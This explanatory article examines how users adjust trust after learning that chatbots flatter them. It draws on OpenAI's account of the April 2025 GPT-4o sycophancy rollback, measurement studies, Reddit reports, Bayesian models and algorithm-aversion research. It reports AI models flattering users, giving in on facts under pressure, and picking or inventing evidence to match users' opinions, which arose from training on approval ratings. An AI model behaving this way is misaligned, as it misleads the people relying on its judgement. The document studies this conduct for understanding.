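# How users recalibrate trust after discovering an AI was flattering them

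## What flattery by an AI is, and how users find out

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT tend to agree with their users and praise them, whether or not the user is right or the work is good. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. Flattery is sycophancy about the user's own work, ideas or character, as when a chatbot calls a weak business plan brilliant. Some people rely on such praise for a while before they discover that the chatbot routinely gives it regardless of merit. Researchers have only begun to study how much people trust and use a chatbot after this discovery.

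In April 2025, a large number of ChatGPT users had the chance to learn at the same time that the chatbot had been flattering them. OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, rolled out an update to its model GPT-4o on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. After monitoring usage and feedback for two days, it decided by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a post from the same week, OpenAI described the withdrawn model's answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Anyone who had shown the chatbot a poem or a plan that weekend could now read on OpenAI's site that much of the praise was due to a mistake in training.

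OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a longer account on 2 May. The company's automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in advance had liked it. Some in-house experts thought the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and relied on the users' response. It did not announce the change because it expected the difference to be subtle. The episode provides little evidence about trust, because OpenAI gave no figures in either post on whether people afterwards believed ChatGPT less or used it differently.

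### Where the flattery comes from

The May post explains how a company can unintentionally produce a flattering model. In the last stage of training, called reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes favour an answer because it agrees with them, so a model trained on their approval learns partly to please them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

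Researchers define sycophancy in different ways. According to *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a popular definition in the literature comes from Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, who call a model sycophantic when it matches the user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. This covers agreement but not praise. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates the two. In sycophantic agreement, the model echoes a user's claim although it would otherwise have given a different answer. In sycophantic praise, it compliments the user directly, whatever the merit of the claim. A chatbot can do either without the other, so a user who has learned to ignore the compliments may still trust the agreement.

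Of course some praise is deserved, and a definition has to allow for that. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, count praise as sycophantic when it exceeds what the user's contribution and expected ability warrant. A five-year-old who gets a sum right has earned a "great job", and an engineer who gets the same sum right has not. To put numbers on this, they give each contribution a quality V and each user an expected level E, both between 0 and 1. The praise warranted, W, rises with the difference V − E along an S-shaped curve that levels off at a ceiling. If P is the amount of praise in the response, then

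excess praise = max(0, P − W),

so a response that praises too little scores zero. The researchers fitted the curve to their own judgements of what was excessive, and two experienced schoolteachers who labelled responses independently agreed with them only moderately. The threshold is to that extent a matter of taste.

By this measure, 15.1% of responses from GPT-5.4 contained sycophantic praise, compared with 12.0% from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 29.0% from Qwen3 30B and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash. Rates varied widely by subject. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised in 0.3% of its responses on chemistry questions and in 41.9% on moral reasoning, where there is no answer key to check the praise against. Adding "What do you think?" to a user's message raised GPT-5.4's rate from 7.1% to 15.2%. Most of the excess praise was for the user's work rather than their talents or effort, and the models often presented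 ordinary remarks as unusually insightful.

The finding most relevant to how users discover flattery is that the praise varied little. Vennemeyer and colleagues sorted the interactions into tenths by how much praise each one warranted. From the bottom tenth to the top, the warranted amount rose nearly 200-fold for GPT-5.4, while the amount the model gave rose only about fourfold. Users therefore learn rather little about their work from such a model's compliments, but to see this they would need to know how it responds to everyone else.

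### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is a user's belief that the AI is competent and honest, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is what the user does with the AI's output, such as following advice or changing a judgement. The distinction comes from research on autopilots, ships and factories. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, which trust guides but does not fully determine. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. A chatbot user might do the reverse and copy an answer despite professing distrust, so a questionnaire alone cannot show whether anyone has changed their habits.

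Calibration is the match between how much a user relies on an AI and how reliable it is on that kind of question. Lee and See compared the machine's capabilities with the person's trust, while later work often looks at reliance instead. People can rely on a machine too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty left a faulty navigation system in charge while the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground, whereas operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See also wrote of functional specificity, meaning trust that differs from one function of a machine to another. Users need a good deal of it with a chatbot that is reliable on chemistry but gushes about essays. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI tools for lawyers, gives two rates for measuring calibration with a given tool and task: how often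 people accept correct output, and how often they catch wrong output.

### How much trust there is to lose

Flattery seems to raise trust while it goes unnoticed. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence. The researchers first found that 11 leading models endorsed users' past or proposed actions 49% more often than people did. The models also took the poster's side in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had voted that the poster was in the wrong.

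The team then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, with 804 and 801 people, participants imagined themselves in one of these disputes and read a reply that either backed them or sided with the forum. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot over eight turns. Those who got sycophantic replies rated them 9 to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use the AI again. They also reported 6 to 8% more trust in the AI's capability and 6 to 9% more in its integrity, or roughly half a point on a seven-point scale. In the live chats, they were about 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and about 10% less willing to make amends.

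These are modest gains in trust from a single conversation. Perhaps more telling, participants often called the sycophantic models "objective", "fair" or "honest". Someone who believes that has more to revise on discovering the flattery than someone who merely found the chatbot pleasant. Cheng and colleagues also varied what people believed about who wrote the reply. Participants who thought an AI had written it trusted it less than those who thought a person had, but it swayed both groups equally. This is evidence about the effect of knowing that an adviser is a machine, not about the effect of discovering flattery, because no participant learned that the model was flattering them.

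Another limit of the experiments is that the comparison replies told people they were wrong, so part of the difference in trust could be a penalty for criticism. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) helps with this because it included an ordinary assistant. The study used four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one told to judge claims on their merits (the "objective" version), one told to be mildly sycophantic, one told to be strongly sycophantic, and one given no instructions beyond its defaults. 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one version, and another 198 each used one for feedback on emails they had drafted.

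In the policy discussions, participants gave the objective version an average trust rating of 3.73 out of 5, compared with 4.26 for the default. They also found it less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. The finished emails were about equally good in all four groups. The two sycophantic versions did no better than the default, probably because the default was already sycophantic. On the benchmark tests, the default sided with users' stated opinions at least 71.7% of the time. When a user said that they really liked a piece of work, its feedback became warmer in 94.7% of the comparisons that showed any difference. It also gave way on facts, ending up correct on 59.6% of questions after a simulated user had repeatedly pressed a wrong answer, compared with 81.9% for the objective version.

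Users' trust in the ordinary product is therefore at stake, even without a special malfunction like the one in April 2025. Naveed and Fain point out that their instructions changed tone as well as agreement, so participants may have rated the objective version lower because of its tone. They also did not tell participants about the sycophancy.

### Who notices

In short encounters, most people may not notice that an AI is flattering them. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates with a basic knowledge of machine learning to repair two faulty models. Each student used a sycophantic chatbot, which endorsed mistaken ideas, for one task and a corrective chatbot for the other. On average, students achieved 49.3% of the possible improvement with the corrective chatbot and 4.8% with the sycophantic one, which was not statistically distinguishable from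 zero. Yet they rated the two chatbots similarly for helpfulness and reliability.

In interviews afterwards, 12 of the 24 students said they had noticed no difference. Another five had noticed something but put it down to formatting, tone or depth of explanation. Only seven described a difference related to sycophancy. Several students blamed themselves, and one thought the sycophantic chatbot had offered no alternatives because the student had not asked open questions. Knowing that chatbots can be sycophantic did not seem to help much. Asked about chatbots in daily life, 12 students described them shifting their answers to keep agreeing with the user. Going by the participant numbers in the paper, only four of those 12 had spotted the sycophancy in the session they had just finished.

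The sample is small, the tasks lasted 10 to 15 minutes, and Bo and colleagues manipulated agreement but not praise. Praise ought to be easier to notice than agreement, and a few of the students said that they already take an upbeat, agreeable tone as a sign that the answer may be wrong. Recognising that praise is undeserved is harder, because it takes knowledge that novices mostly lack.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) studies people who did notice flattery and wrote about it. The researchers searched the Reddit community r/ChatGPT with 73 search terms and collected 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments by 54,014 users, all from July to December 2025. They read part of this material closely to identify themes, then estimated how common each theme was by counting words. The percentages call for caution because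 the search terms included "letter", "press", "upset" and "political bias", so the collection must contain a good deal unrelated to flattery, and because counting words doesn't distinguish complaints from jokes. The researchers paraphrased the quotations to protect the posters.

Some users had grown tired of stock phrases. One complained that every technical answer opened by congratulating them on the question. Others ran tests. A user who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up deliberately gave it weak business logic and found that it supported every suggestion. Some pretended to be a different person to see whether the verdict would change. Many compared ChatGPT's answers with books, search results or what they remembered of earlier versions' answers. Some of them gave the same prompt to Claude or Gemini, which criticised what ChatGPT had praised. Others got opposite answers when they rephrased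 a question about dental care or car repair.

Nearly all of these methods give users a comparison that a single conversation lacks. This may explain why the students in the debugging study so often missed the pattern, since they had two chatbots but used each on a different problem. Users also learn somewhat different things from each method. The start-up founder learned that ChatGPT's approval did not depend on merit, while the person who caught contradictions about dentistry had reason to doubt the factual answers too.

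### What users do about it

The most visible response in the Reddit material was trying to make the chatbot less flattering. About 8% of the discussion, by word count, concerned custom instructions and prompts against sycophancy. Users told ChatGPT to challenge faulty reasoning, asked it for their blind spots, gave it a sterner character, or worded their questions to hide the answer they hoped for. One user reported that instructions beginning with "Be" worked better than ones beginning with "You are". These methods did not work for everyone, and some users felt that the customised chatbot had become less intelligent.

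Other users left the chatbot as it was and changed how they read its answers. One had learned to skip the compliments and go straight to the content. Some users switched to a competitor. Others gave up personal conversation with AI or kept AI only for practical tasks. The same person can respond in more than one way. The start-up founder who planted the bad ideas also described custom instructions that made ChatGPT push back and, in another comment, a move to Grok, a rival chatbot.

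Some users approved of the flattery. In the word count, 9.96% of the discussion was positive in feeling and 9.46% was negative, but the measure is too crude for such a small difference to show which was more common. Noshin and colleagues found that the users who defended the flattery were often dealing with trauma, low self-esteem or isolation. They valued the warmth, and some credited it with saving their lives. Such attachments became visible when users protested OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o.

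Explicit talk of lost trust was rarer, at about 1.29%. One user said that ChatGPT conceded every objection, even mistaken ones, and that this made its evaluations worthless. Another said they had been sure a project would succeed because ChatGPT had told them so. When they learned that the people-pleasing was, as they understood it, deliberate, they lost all motivation, gave up the project and could no longer tell what was real. Posters disagreed about what caused the flattery. Some blamed the training process, many suspected a business decision to keep people engaged, and others thought users had caused it by rewarding agreement.

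Four terms describe these responses. Overcorrection means discounting the AI's output by more than its bias justifies, and undercorrection means discounting it by less. Blanket distrust is overcorrection that spreads to outputs the flattery did not affect, or to other AIs. The user who could no longer tell what was real comes close to this. Selective discounting means giving less weight to praise and agreement while relying on other outputs as before, which is functional specificity applied to a flattering AI. The user who distrusted ChatGPT's evaluations but complained of nothing else seems to be an example.

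The labels are harder to apply than to define because each depends on how biased the output was, and a Reddit post does not establish that. Someone who skips the compliments seems to be discounting selectively, but if they then accept the chatbot's favourable verdict on a business plan, the flattery has still influenced them and they have undercorrected. A user who enjoys the praise as comfort, and would never treat it as an appraisal, may need no correction at all. Doubt about factual answers can look like blanket distrust and yet be reasonable, given how often the default model in Naveed and Fain's tests gave in on facts under pressure.

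The posts also cannot show how common each response is. People who never noticed the flattery do not write about it, and people who gave up on chatbots have less reason to visit a forum devoted to one. Reports like these are still the most direct evidence available, because the people who wrote them had used the chatbot before they discovered the flattery. In experiments, researchers mostly warn participants about the flattery before they encounter it. This allows random assignment and careful measurement, but forewarned participants have not yet relied on the praise and have no earlier judgement to revise. A larger and older body of research covers trust after a person has lied or a machine has failed. It often includes the stage of finding out, which chatbot experiments tend to lack. Its relevance depends on whether users see a flattering chatbot as more like a dishonest colleague or a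 faulty gauge.

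## How much a user should discount praise from a flatterer

Judging whether a user has overcorrected or undercorrected requires knowing the correct response. Probability theory gives one for simple cases. Praise is evidence of good work only to the extent that the reviewer would have been less likely to praise bad work. This is a standard for what a well-informed user should believe, and it isn't evidence about what users do.

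### Praise and criticism as evidence

Suppose a user thinks a draft has a 30% chance of being good. An honest reviewer praises 80% of good drafts and 20% of weak ones. Out of 1,000 such drafts, 300 are good, and the reviewer praises 240 of them. The other 700 are weak, and the reviewer praises 140 of them. Of the 380 drafts that receive praise, 240 are good, so praise should raise the user's estimate that the draft is good from 30% to 63%.

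If 300 of 1,000 drafts are good, a flatterer that praises 98% of good drafts and 90% of weak ones will praise 294 good drafts and 630 weak ones. Its praise therefore raises the chance that a draft is good only from 30% to 32% (294 out of 924).

The likelihood ratio captures the difference in one number. It is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. For the honest reviewer's praise it is 80/20, or 4, and for the flatterer's it is 98/90, or about 1.09. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, multiplies the old odds by this ratio:

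new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The user starts with odds of 3 to 7 that the draft is good. Praise from the honest reviewer raises the odds to 12 to 7, while praise from the flatterer raises them only to about 3.3 to 7. Praise from a reviewer who praised everything would have a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, so the odds would stay at 3 to 7.

| Reviewer | Praises good drafts | Praises weak drafts | Chance draft is good after praise | Chance after criticism |
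|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 80% | 20% | 63% | 10% |
| Flatterer | 98% | 90% | 32% | 8% |

As the last column shows, criticism from the flatterer is rare, but it is slightly stronger evidence that a draft is weak than criticism from the honest reviewer. The flatterer criticises 10% of weak drafts and 2% of good ones, so a weak draft is five times as likely to draw criticism. For the honest reviewer, it is four times as likely. This result depends on the numbers chosen. If the flatterer criticised 8% of good drafts instead of 2%, its criticism would depend little on quality and would lower the chance that a draft is good only to about 26%.

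A user who learns of the flattery and ignores the reviewer altogether will keep an estimate of 30% whatever the reviewer says. That estimate is off by only 2 percentage points after praise, but by 22 after criticism. The flatterer criticises only 76 drafts in 1,000, so the user may not notice the larger error for a long time. A user who still treats the praise as honest is off by 31 points on the other 924. For judging drafts, then, undercorrecting is a much worse mistake here than ignoring the reviewer. Blanket distrust probably does more harm outside this example, when the user no longer believes sound answers about chemistry or code.

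The value of a flatterer's opinion also depends on the decision. It helps someone who would scrap the draft if its chance of being good were below 20%, but not someone who would submit it only if it were more likely good than not, because neither reply raises that chance above 32%.

The same arithmetic applies to a chatbot that a user has instructed to be harsh, as some of the Reddit users in Noshin and colleagues' study did. If it then criticises 98% of weak drafts and 90% of good ones, its criticism lowers the chance that a draft is good only from 30% to 28%. Its criticism now tells the user as little as its praise did before, but its rare praise has become informative.

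Errors grow when a user asks repeatedly. If the flatterer praises the draft in three separate conversations and the user takes these for three independent honest opinions, the chance appears to rise from 30% to 63%, then 87%, then 96%. With the flatterer's true rates, it should reach 36% at most, and less if the three replies repeat one another. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes the general problem, in which a user who reasons correctly but mistakes examples chosen to fit their hypothesis for a fair sample grows more confident without getting closer to the truth. On discovering the flattery, this user should return to the original 30% and count the praise again at its proper value, rather than just lower the 96%.

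### Estimating how often a chatbot praises weak work

Real chatbots do not come with published praise rates, but a user can estimate one by submitting work they know to be weak. Suppose they submit ten deliberately weak drafts and the chatbot praises nine. If the user had no idea of the rate beforehand and considered every value from 0 to 100% equally likely (a "uniform prior"), the best estimate is

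(9 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 83%.

The added 1 and 2 come from the prior and pull the estimate a little towards 50%, which is sensible after only ten trials. The estimate is still quite uncertain, with a 95% chance that the rate lies between about 59% and 98%.

Even so, ten trials are enough to settle whether the chatbot is a flatterer. The honest reviewer in the example would praise nine of ten weak drafts about four times in a million, while the flatterer would do so 39% of the time. The trials also do much to correct the user's beliefs. If the chatbot praises 98% of good drafts and 83% of weak ones, its praise raises the chance that a draft is good from 30% to about 34%. Across the whole range of uncertainty in the 83% rate, that chance is between 30% and 42%, well below the 63% that an honest reviewer's praise would justify.

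The start-up founder on Reddit who fed ChatGPT bad business logic was running a version of this test. The test estimates how often the chatbot praises flawed work, but the likelihood ratio also depends on how often it praises good work, which the user must still guess. Planted mistakes may also be cruder than the ones people make unknowingly, so the chatbot would catch more of them and seem more honest than it is. The result also applies only to the kind of work tested and the way the user asked for feedback. Rates of overpraise differ so much between subjects that a test with chemistry questions would reveal little about the chatbot's verdict on an essay.

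### Inflated scores and squeezed scores

When a chatbot gives scores rather than plain praise or criticism, how much a user should discount them depends on how the chatbot inflates them. Suppose it adds two points to every mark out of ten, so a draft worth 4 gets 6. A user who knows this can subtract two to recover the true mark, except when the chatbot gives a 10, because drafts worth 8, 9 and 10 all get that mark.

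Subtracting a fixed amount from the chatbot's marks doesn't work if the chatbot squeezes them into a narrow band, so that a draft worth 3 gets 8.3 and a draft worth 7 gets 8.7. In principle the user could stretch the scale back out by multiplying each difference by ten, but this would also multiply any random variation by ten. If the marks vary by half a point from one attempt to the next, that variation is larger than the 0.4-point gap between the poor draft and the decent one, and no correction by the user can recover the difference.

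Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, drew a similar distinction for people who choose their words to protect their reputation. If listeners can work out what the speaker really means, only the wording has changed. The problem is more serious when the information itself is lost. Chatbot praise seems closer to this second case, since it varied so little with merit in Vennemeyer and colleagues' tests. A user can lower their opinion of all their praised work by a suitable amount and still not know which pieces were good.

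Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, offer a model of the simpler case, in which the AI shifts its message by some amount in the direction the user already favours. A rational user first subtracts the average shift. How far they then move towards the corrected message depends on three variances, which measure how widely each quantity spreads around its average:

weight = U / (U + A + F),

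where U is the uncertainty in the user's own estimate, A is the AI's random error and F is the variation in how much it flatters. Say the user would give their draft a 5, the chatbot gives it a 9, and its marks run two points high on average. The corrected mark is 7. With U = 4, A = 1 and flattery that is always exactly two points (F = 0), the weight is 0.8 and the user should settle on 6.6. If the flattery varies a good deal (F = 4), the weight falls to 0.44 and the user should settle on 5.9. Predictable flattery calls only for subtraction, while erratic flattery also calls for less reliance on what remains.

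A user's discount can also go out of date. In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, users who expect a certain amount of flattery treat anything beyond it as real information. A ChatGPT user who was used to the chatbot's ordinary level of praise before the April 2025 update would therefore have taken the extra praise that came with it as real. Someone who adjusted to the update and kept the same discount after OpenAI withdrew it would have discounted praise too much.

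Conlon and Schwardmann built the model to explain an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision. Participants indicated which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with an AI, which offered 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. Yet people with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had no chat. When the researchers made the AI more sycophantic, the chats no longer brought people closer together. This pattern is consistent with users discounting the AI's arguments for the usual amount of flattery. But in the same model, users who don't discount at all also move towards the other side if the two sides start far enough apart, so the convergence alone does not establish that anyone was correcting for flattery. The experiment also did not test what happens when users discover that the AI was flattering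 them.

### Measuring how far people follow advice

To compare users with a standard like this, researchers need to measure how much a piece of advice moves someone. The usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance between one's first estimate and the advice that one moves after hearing it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, uses the year the Suez Canal opened as a sample question. Someone first estimates 1905, and an adviser suggests 1830. If the person then settles on 1885, they have moved 20 of the 75 years toward the advice, giving it a weight of 0.27. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it. The canal opened in 1869, so the ideal weight here would have been 0.48.

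Yaniv also found an average weight of 0.27. He asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events, showed them estimates by other students, and paid them for accuracy. Since the advice came from people much like themselves, weighting it equally with their own opinion would have been reasonable, but 28 of the 30 gave it less than half the weight on average. Yaniv's explanation is that people can recall the reasons for their own estimate but not those behind someone else's. The study involved no AI or flattery, but its participants underused even honest advice, so a low weight after discovering flattery doesn't by itself show that trust has collapsed. One also needs to know how much weight the same people, or similar ones, gave the advice before the discovery.

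The same average can also result from different individual behavior. *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) presents a model in which people first decide whether to ignore advice, adopt it outright or compromise, and those who compromise then choose how much weight to give it. An average weight of 0.27 could come from everybody moving about a quarter of the way toward the advice, or from 27% of people adopting it and the rest ignoring it. A fall in the average after users discover the flattery could therefore mean that all of them had become a little more cautious or that a few had begun ignoring the advice.

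Flattery also makes the weight of advice harder to interpret, because the formula uses the advice as given. The user who hears 9, subtracts two and moves from 5 to 6.6 has given the corrected mark a weight of 0.8, but the formula gives 0.4, as though the user had half ignored the chatbot. If the chatbot gives the draft a 6, the corrected mark is 4 and the user should move down to 4.2, away from the advice, which makes the weight of advice −0.8. Yaniv treats the measure as well defined only when the final estimate lies between the first estimate and the advice, as it did in over 95% of his cases. Sensible users may often fall outside that range when they know the chatbot is a flatterer, so a study that excludes such answers would lose some of the best corrections.

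### How an adviser gains and loses credibility

So far the user has known that the adviser is a flatterer, but more often they have to infer it from the advice. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a person who must repeatedly decide whether to trust an adviser with uncertain motives. The adviser may be a friend, who tells the truth, or an enemy, who gains when the person chooses badly. An enemy who lied at once would soon be ignored, so they do better to build credibility by giving accurate information for a while and then use it for a well-timed lie, which destroys that credibility once exposed.

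*Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) works through a similar game in which a board hires someone for five periods, believing there is a one in three chance that the candidate shares its aims. A disloyal candidate does best to behave well for the first three periods, as a loyal one would, so the board's belief should stay at one in three. In the fourth period a disloyal candidate would behave well only half the time, so good behaviour then raises the belief to one half. A lapse at any point reduces it to zero. As with praise for a draft, good behaviour is evidence only to the extent that a disloyal candidate would have been less likely to show it.

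In these models, a lie reveals that the adviser is dishonest, but flattery seldom does, because readers can honestly disagree about a draft. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extended Sobel's model to advisers with imperfect information, whose wrong statements could be honest mistakes. They showed that dishonest advisers could then manipulate their audience repeatedly without the audience ever becoming certain that it was being manipulated.

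Morris studied an adviser whose possible bias always runs in one direction, which is closer to flattery. One of his examples is a journal editor who thinks a referee may be biased in favour of a paper. In this model, a favourable report always lowers the adviser's reputation, even if it turns out to be right, and an unfavourable one always raises it. In the draft example, suppose the user thinks the reviewer is equally likely to be honest or a flatterer. Praise raises the chance that the reviewer is a flatterer from 50% to 71%, and criticism lowers it to 11%. Praise should also raise the user's estimate of the chance that the draft is good, from 30% to 41%.

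These models describe people with plans, so they apply only partly to chatbots. A chatbot that flatters because its training rewarded approval does so from the first conversation, not to build trust it can exploit later. In Sobel's model, the adviser is either a friend or an enemy, so a person who learns it is an enemy is right to stop trusting anything it says. *The Confidence Game* (2026), which models people delegating tasks to AI, instead gives the adviser two hidden qualities, honesty and ability. Under that model, discovering flattery should lower the user's estimate of the chatbot's honesty but need not change their estimate of its ability. How far the distrust should spread depends on whether the tendency to flatter also corrupts other answers, as it did in Naveed and Fain's tests.

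### A simulation of naive and informed users

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated users who reason perfectly and asked how often a sycophantic chatbot would still mislead them. The conversation concerns a claim that is either true or false, such as whether vaccines are safe. The user starts at 50% and goes through 100 rounds, each with four steps:

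1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random according to their current belief. A user who is 70% sure that vaccines are safe says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and a 40% chance of pointing the other way.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. When it is being impartial, it picks one at random and reports it accurately. When it is being sycophantic, it reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just stated, making it up if necessary.
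4. The user revises their belief by Bayes' rule.

The researchers varied how often the chatbot was sycophantic, from never to always in steps of 10%, and ran 10,000 conversations at each setting. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic "delusional spiral" if the user ever became at least 99% confident of the false claim.

A naive user treats every report as impartial, so each one has a likelihood ratio of 60/40, or 1.5, in favour of the claim it supports. The user becomes 99% confident in the false claim once reports for it outnumber reports for the true one by twelve. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It happened significantly more often with a chatbot that was sycophantic in only 10% of its replies, and in half of the conversations with one that was always sycophantic. Reports from an always sycophantic chatbot contain no information, and the user ends up convinced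 of whichever opinion they happened to state early on. A comparison chatbot that made up evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion, misled users less often at every setting, so the damage comes partly from the loop in which the user's opinion shapes the evidence and the evidence strengthens the opinion.

Chandra and colleagues also tested a chatbot that could select evidence but not invent it. This restriction reduced the spirals but didn't eliminate them. With two pieces of evidence to choose from, there is a 64% chance that at least one supports the false claim, so a sycophantic chatbot can usually find something true that supports it.

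The informed user knows exactly how a sycophantic reply works but not how often the chatbot gives one. They start by treating every rate as equally likely, then revise their beliefs about the claim and the chatbot together in each round. On average, these users learned how sycophantic their chatbot was, and spirals were much rarer at every setting. When the chatbot could invent evidence, spirals were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot at sycophancy rates between 10% and 50%. Spirals declined from 60% upwards because constant agreement is easy to detect. The user then discounts the reports and stays about 50% confident in the claim, having learned little about it but not been fooled.

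Moderate sycophancy is harder to detect because an honest chatbot would also agree with the user fairly often. The chatbot that selected true evidence was even harder to detect. It misled informed users more than the chatbot that invented evidence did, and more often as its sycophancy increased. Chandra and colleagues cite measurements that put the sycophancy rate of leading models at 50 to 70%, around the level where the chatbot that invents evidence starts to become detectable. They offer this range only as an order of magnitude.

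A user can discount a chatbot by exactly the right amount and still come to believe something false, so a mistaken belief after a warning does not prove undercorrection. Probability theory limits this risk. An informed user who starts at even odds and updates correctly can reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over the sycophancy rates the user considers possible. Chandra and colleagues accept that the remaining risk is small in some cases, but reply that even 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

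The simulation covers agreement about a fact, not praise for the user's own work, where people may want the compliment to be true. Its users cannot consult friends, books or other chatbots, or test the chatbot by making a claim they know is false to see whether it agrees. Chandra and colleagues study only how beliefs form, not other effects of long conversations, such as withdrawal from friends. The simulation also does not show how real people respond to warnings.

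The informed user was also warned in advance, so they are suspicious from the first round and discount each report as it arrives. Someone who discovers the flattery after 100 rounds has already given the reports full weight. A perfect reasoner with a perfect memory could go back, reweigh every report and reach the same belief as the informed user. An ordinary person may remember only their conclusion, and not how much of it rested on the chatbot's word.

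## The view that discovery leads to too much distrust

On one view, many people who discover that an AI flattered them will more or less throw out all its past verdicts and stop asking for new ones, losing good advice along with the bad. This is simpler than correcting the verdicts one at a time, which is hard for a user who remembers them but not what they were based on. Two kinds of findings support this view. People tend to give up on machines that make mistakes, even when the alternative is worse, and after being deceived once, they grow suspicious of others who had no part in it.

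Most of this evidence is about forecasting software, advertising and government computer systems, so it applies to flattery only by analogy. The closest study is a 2024 experiment with a chatbot that agreed with whatever its users said.

### Giving up on a better forecaster

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports the best-known result. In its first study, 361 people acted as admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done, using data such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. Before the paid part of the study, some participants saw 15 of the model's forecasts next to the true results. Others made 15 forecasts themselves and saw the true results, and the rest did both or neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus, which was a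 dollar for each of ten forecasts that came within five percentiles of the truth.

The model was the better bet in all five studies. People's errors were 15 to 29% larger than the model's when predicting students' success, and 90 to 97% larger in a second task, ranking US states by their number of airline passengers. Of the 741 participants who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model win, yet this group was among the least likely to choose it. The largest study, with 1,036 people online, used the airline task. *Reproducing the original findings*, a re-analysis of its data, gives the counts:

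| Forecasts participants had seen | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 145 of 267 (54%) |
| Only their own | 157 of 261 (60%) |
| Only the model's | 111 of 253 (44%) |
| Both | 106 of 255 (42%) |

This was a mistake, because the model's forecasts would have earned participants 49 cents on average and their own only 30 cents. The pattern also held when people chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, so pride in their own judgement cannot be the whole explanation. Dietvorst and colleagues argue that people judge a model's errors more harshly than a human's. People lost confidence in the model after seeing its errors in all four studies that tested this, but lost confidence in the human forecaster in only one of them, although the human's errors were larger.

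In the large airline study, participants who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only 6 correctly. Those who had seen its forecasts expected 15 or 16, which was closer but still too high, so their error was in which forecaster they chose. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human picked the human. The studies also didn't let participants combine the two forecasts. A user who has lost some confidence in a chatbot can rely on it less without abandoning it, so these studies may exaggerate how readily people stop relying on a model altogether.

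More than one team has found the basic result. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, cite two other papers in which reliance fell more after an algorithm's mistake than after a person's. They also cite an exception, a 2021 study by Berger and colleagues that found no extra drop for an algorithm that could learn.

Human advisers can lose trust quickly too. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, measured how much weight people gave advice in three studies and how much they would pay for it in a fourth. Advisers' reputations formed quickly, and a good one seemed easier to lose than to gain.

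Losing trust faster than one gains it can be rational. In the game with the disloyal job candidate, a single lapse rightly outweighed any amount of good behaviour. With flattery, however, honest behaviour can be the stronger evidence. In the draft-review example, the flatterer praises weak drafts 4.5 times as often as the honest reviewer, but the honest reviewer criticises them eight times as often as the flatterer. If the user knows that a draft is weak, one frank criticism should therefore restore more trust than one undeserved compliment took away. People who revise reputations as Yaniv and Kleinberger describe would instead lose more trust after the compliment than they regained after the criticism.

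### How distrust spreads

The second part of the case is that distrust can spread to those who did nothing wrong. Darke and Ritchie found in *The Defensive Consumer* (2007) that people who had seen one deceptive advertisement responded worse to later ones, both from the same advertiser and from others. In this process, which they call defensive stereotyping, the first deception gives people a low opinion of advertising and marketing in general, which makes the next advertiser less credible. Darke, Ashworth and Main report in *Great expectations and broken promises* (2010) that such distrust can carry over even to unrelated products and companies.

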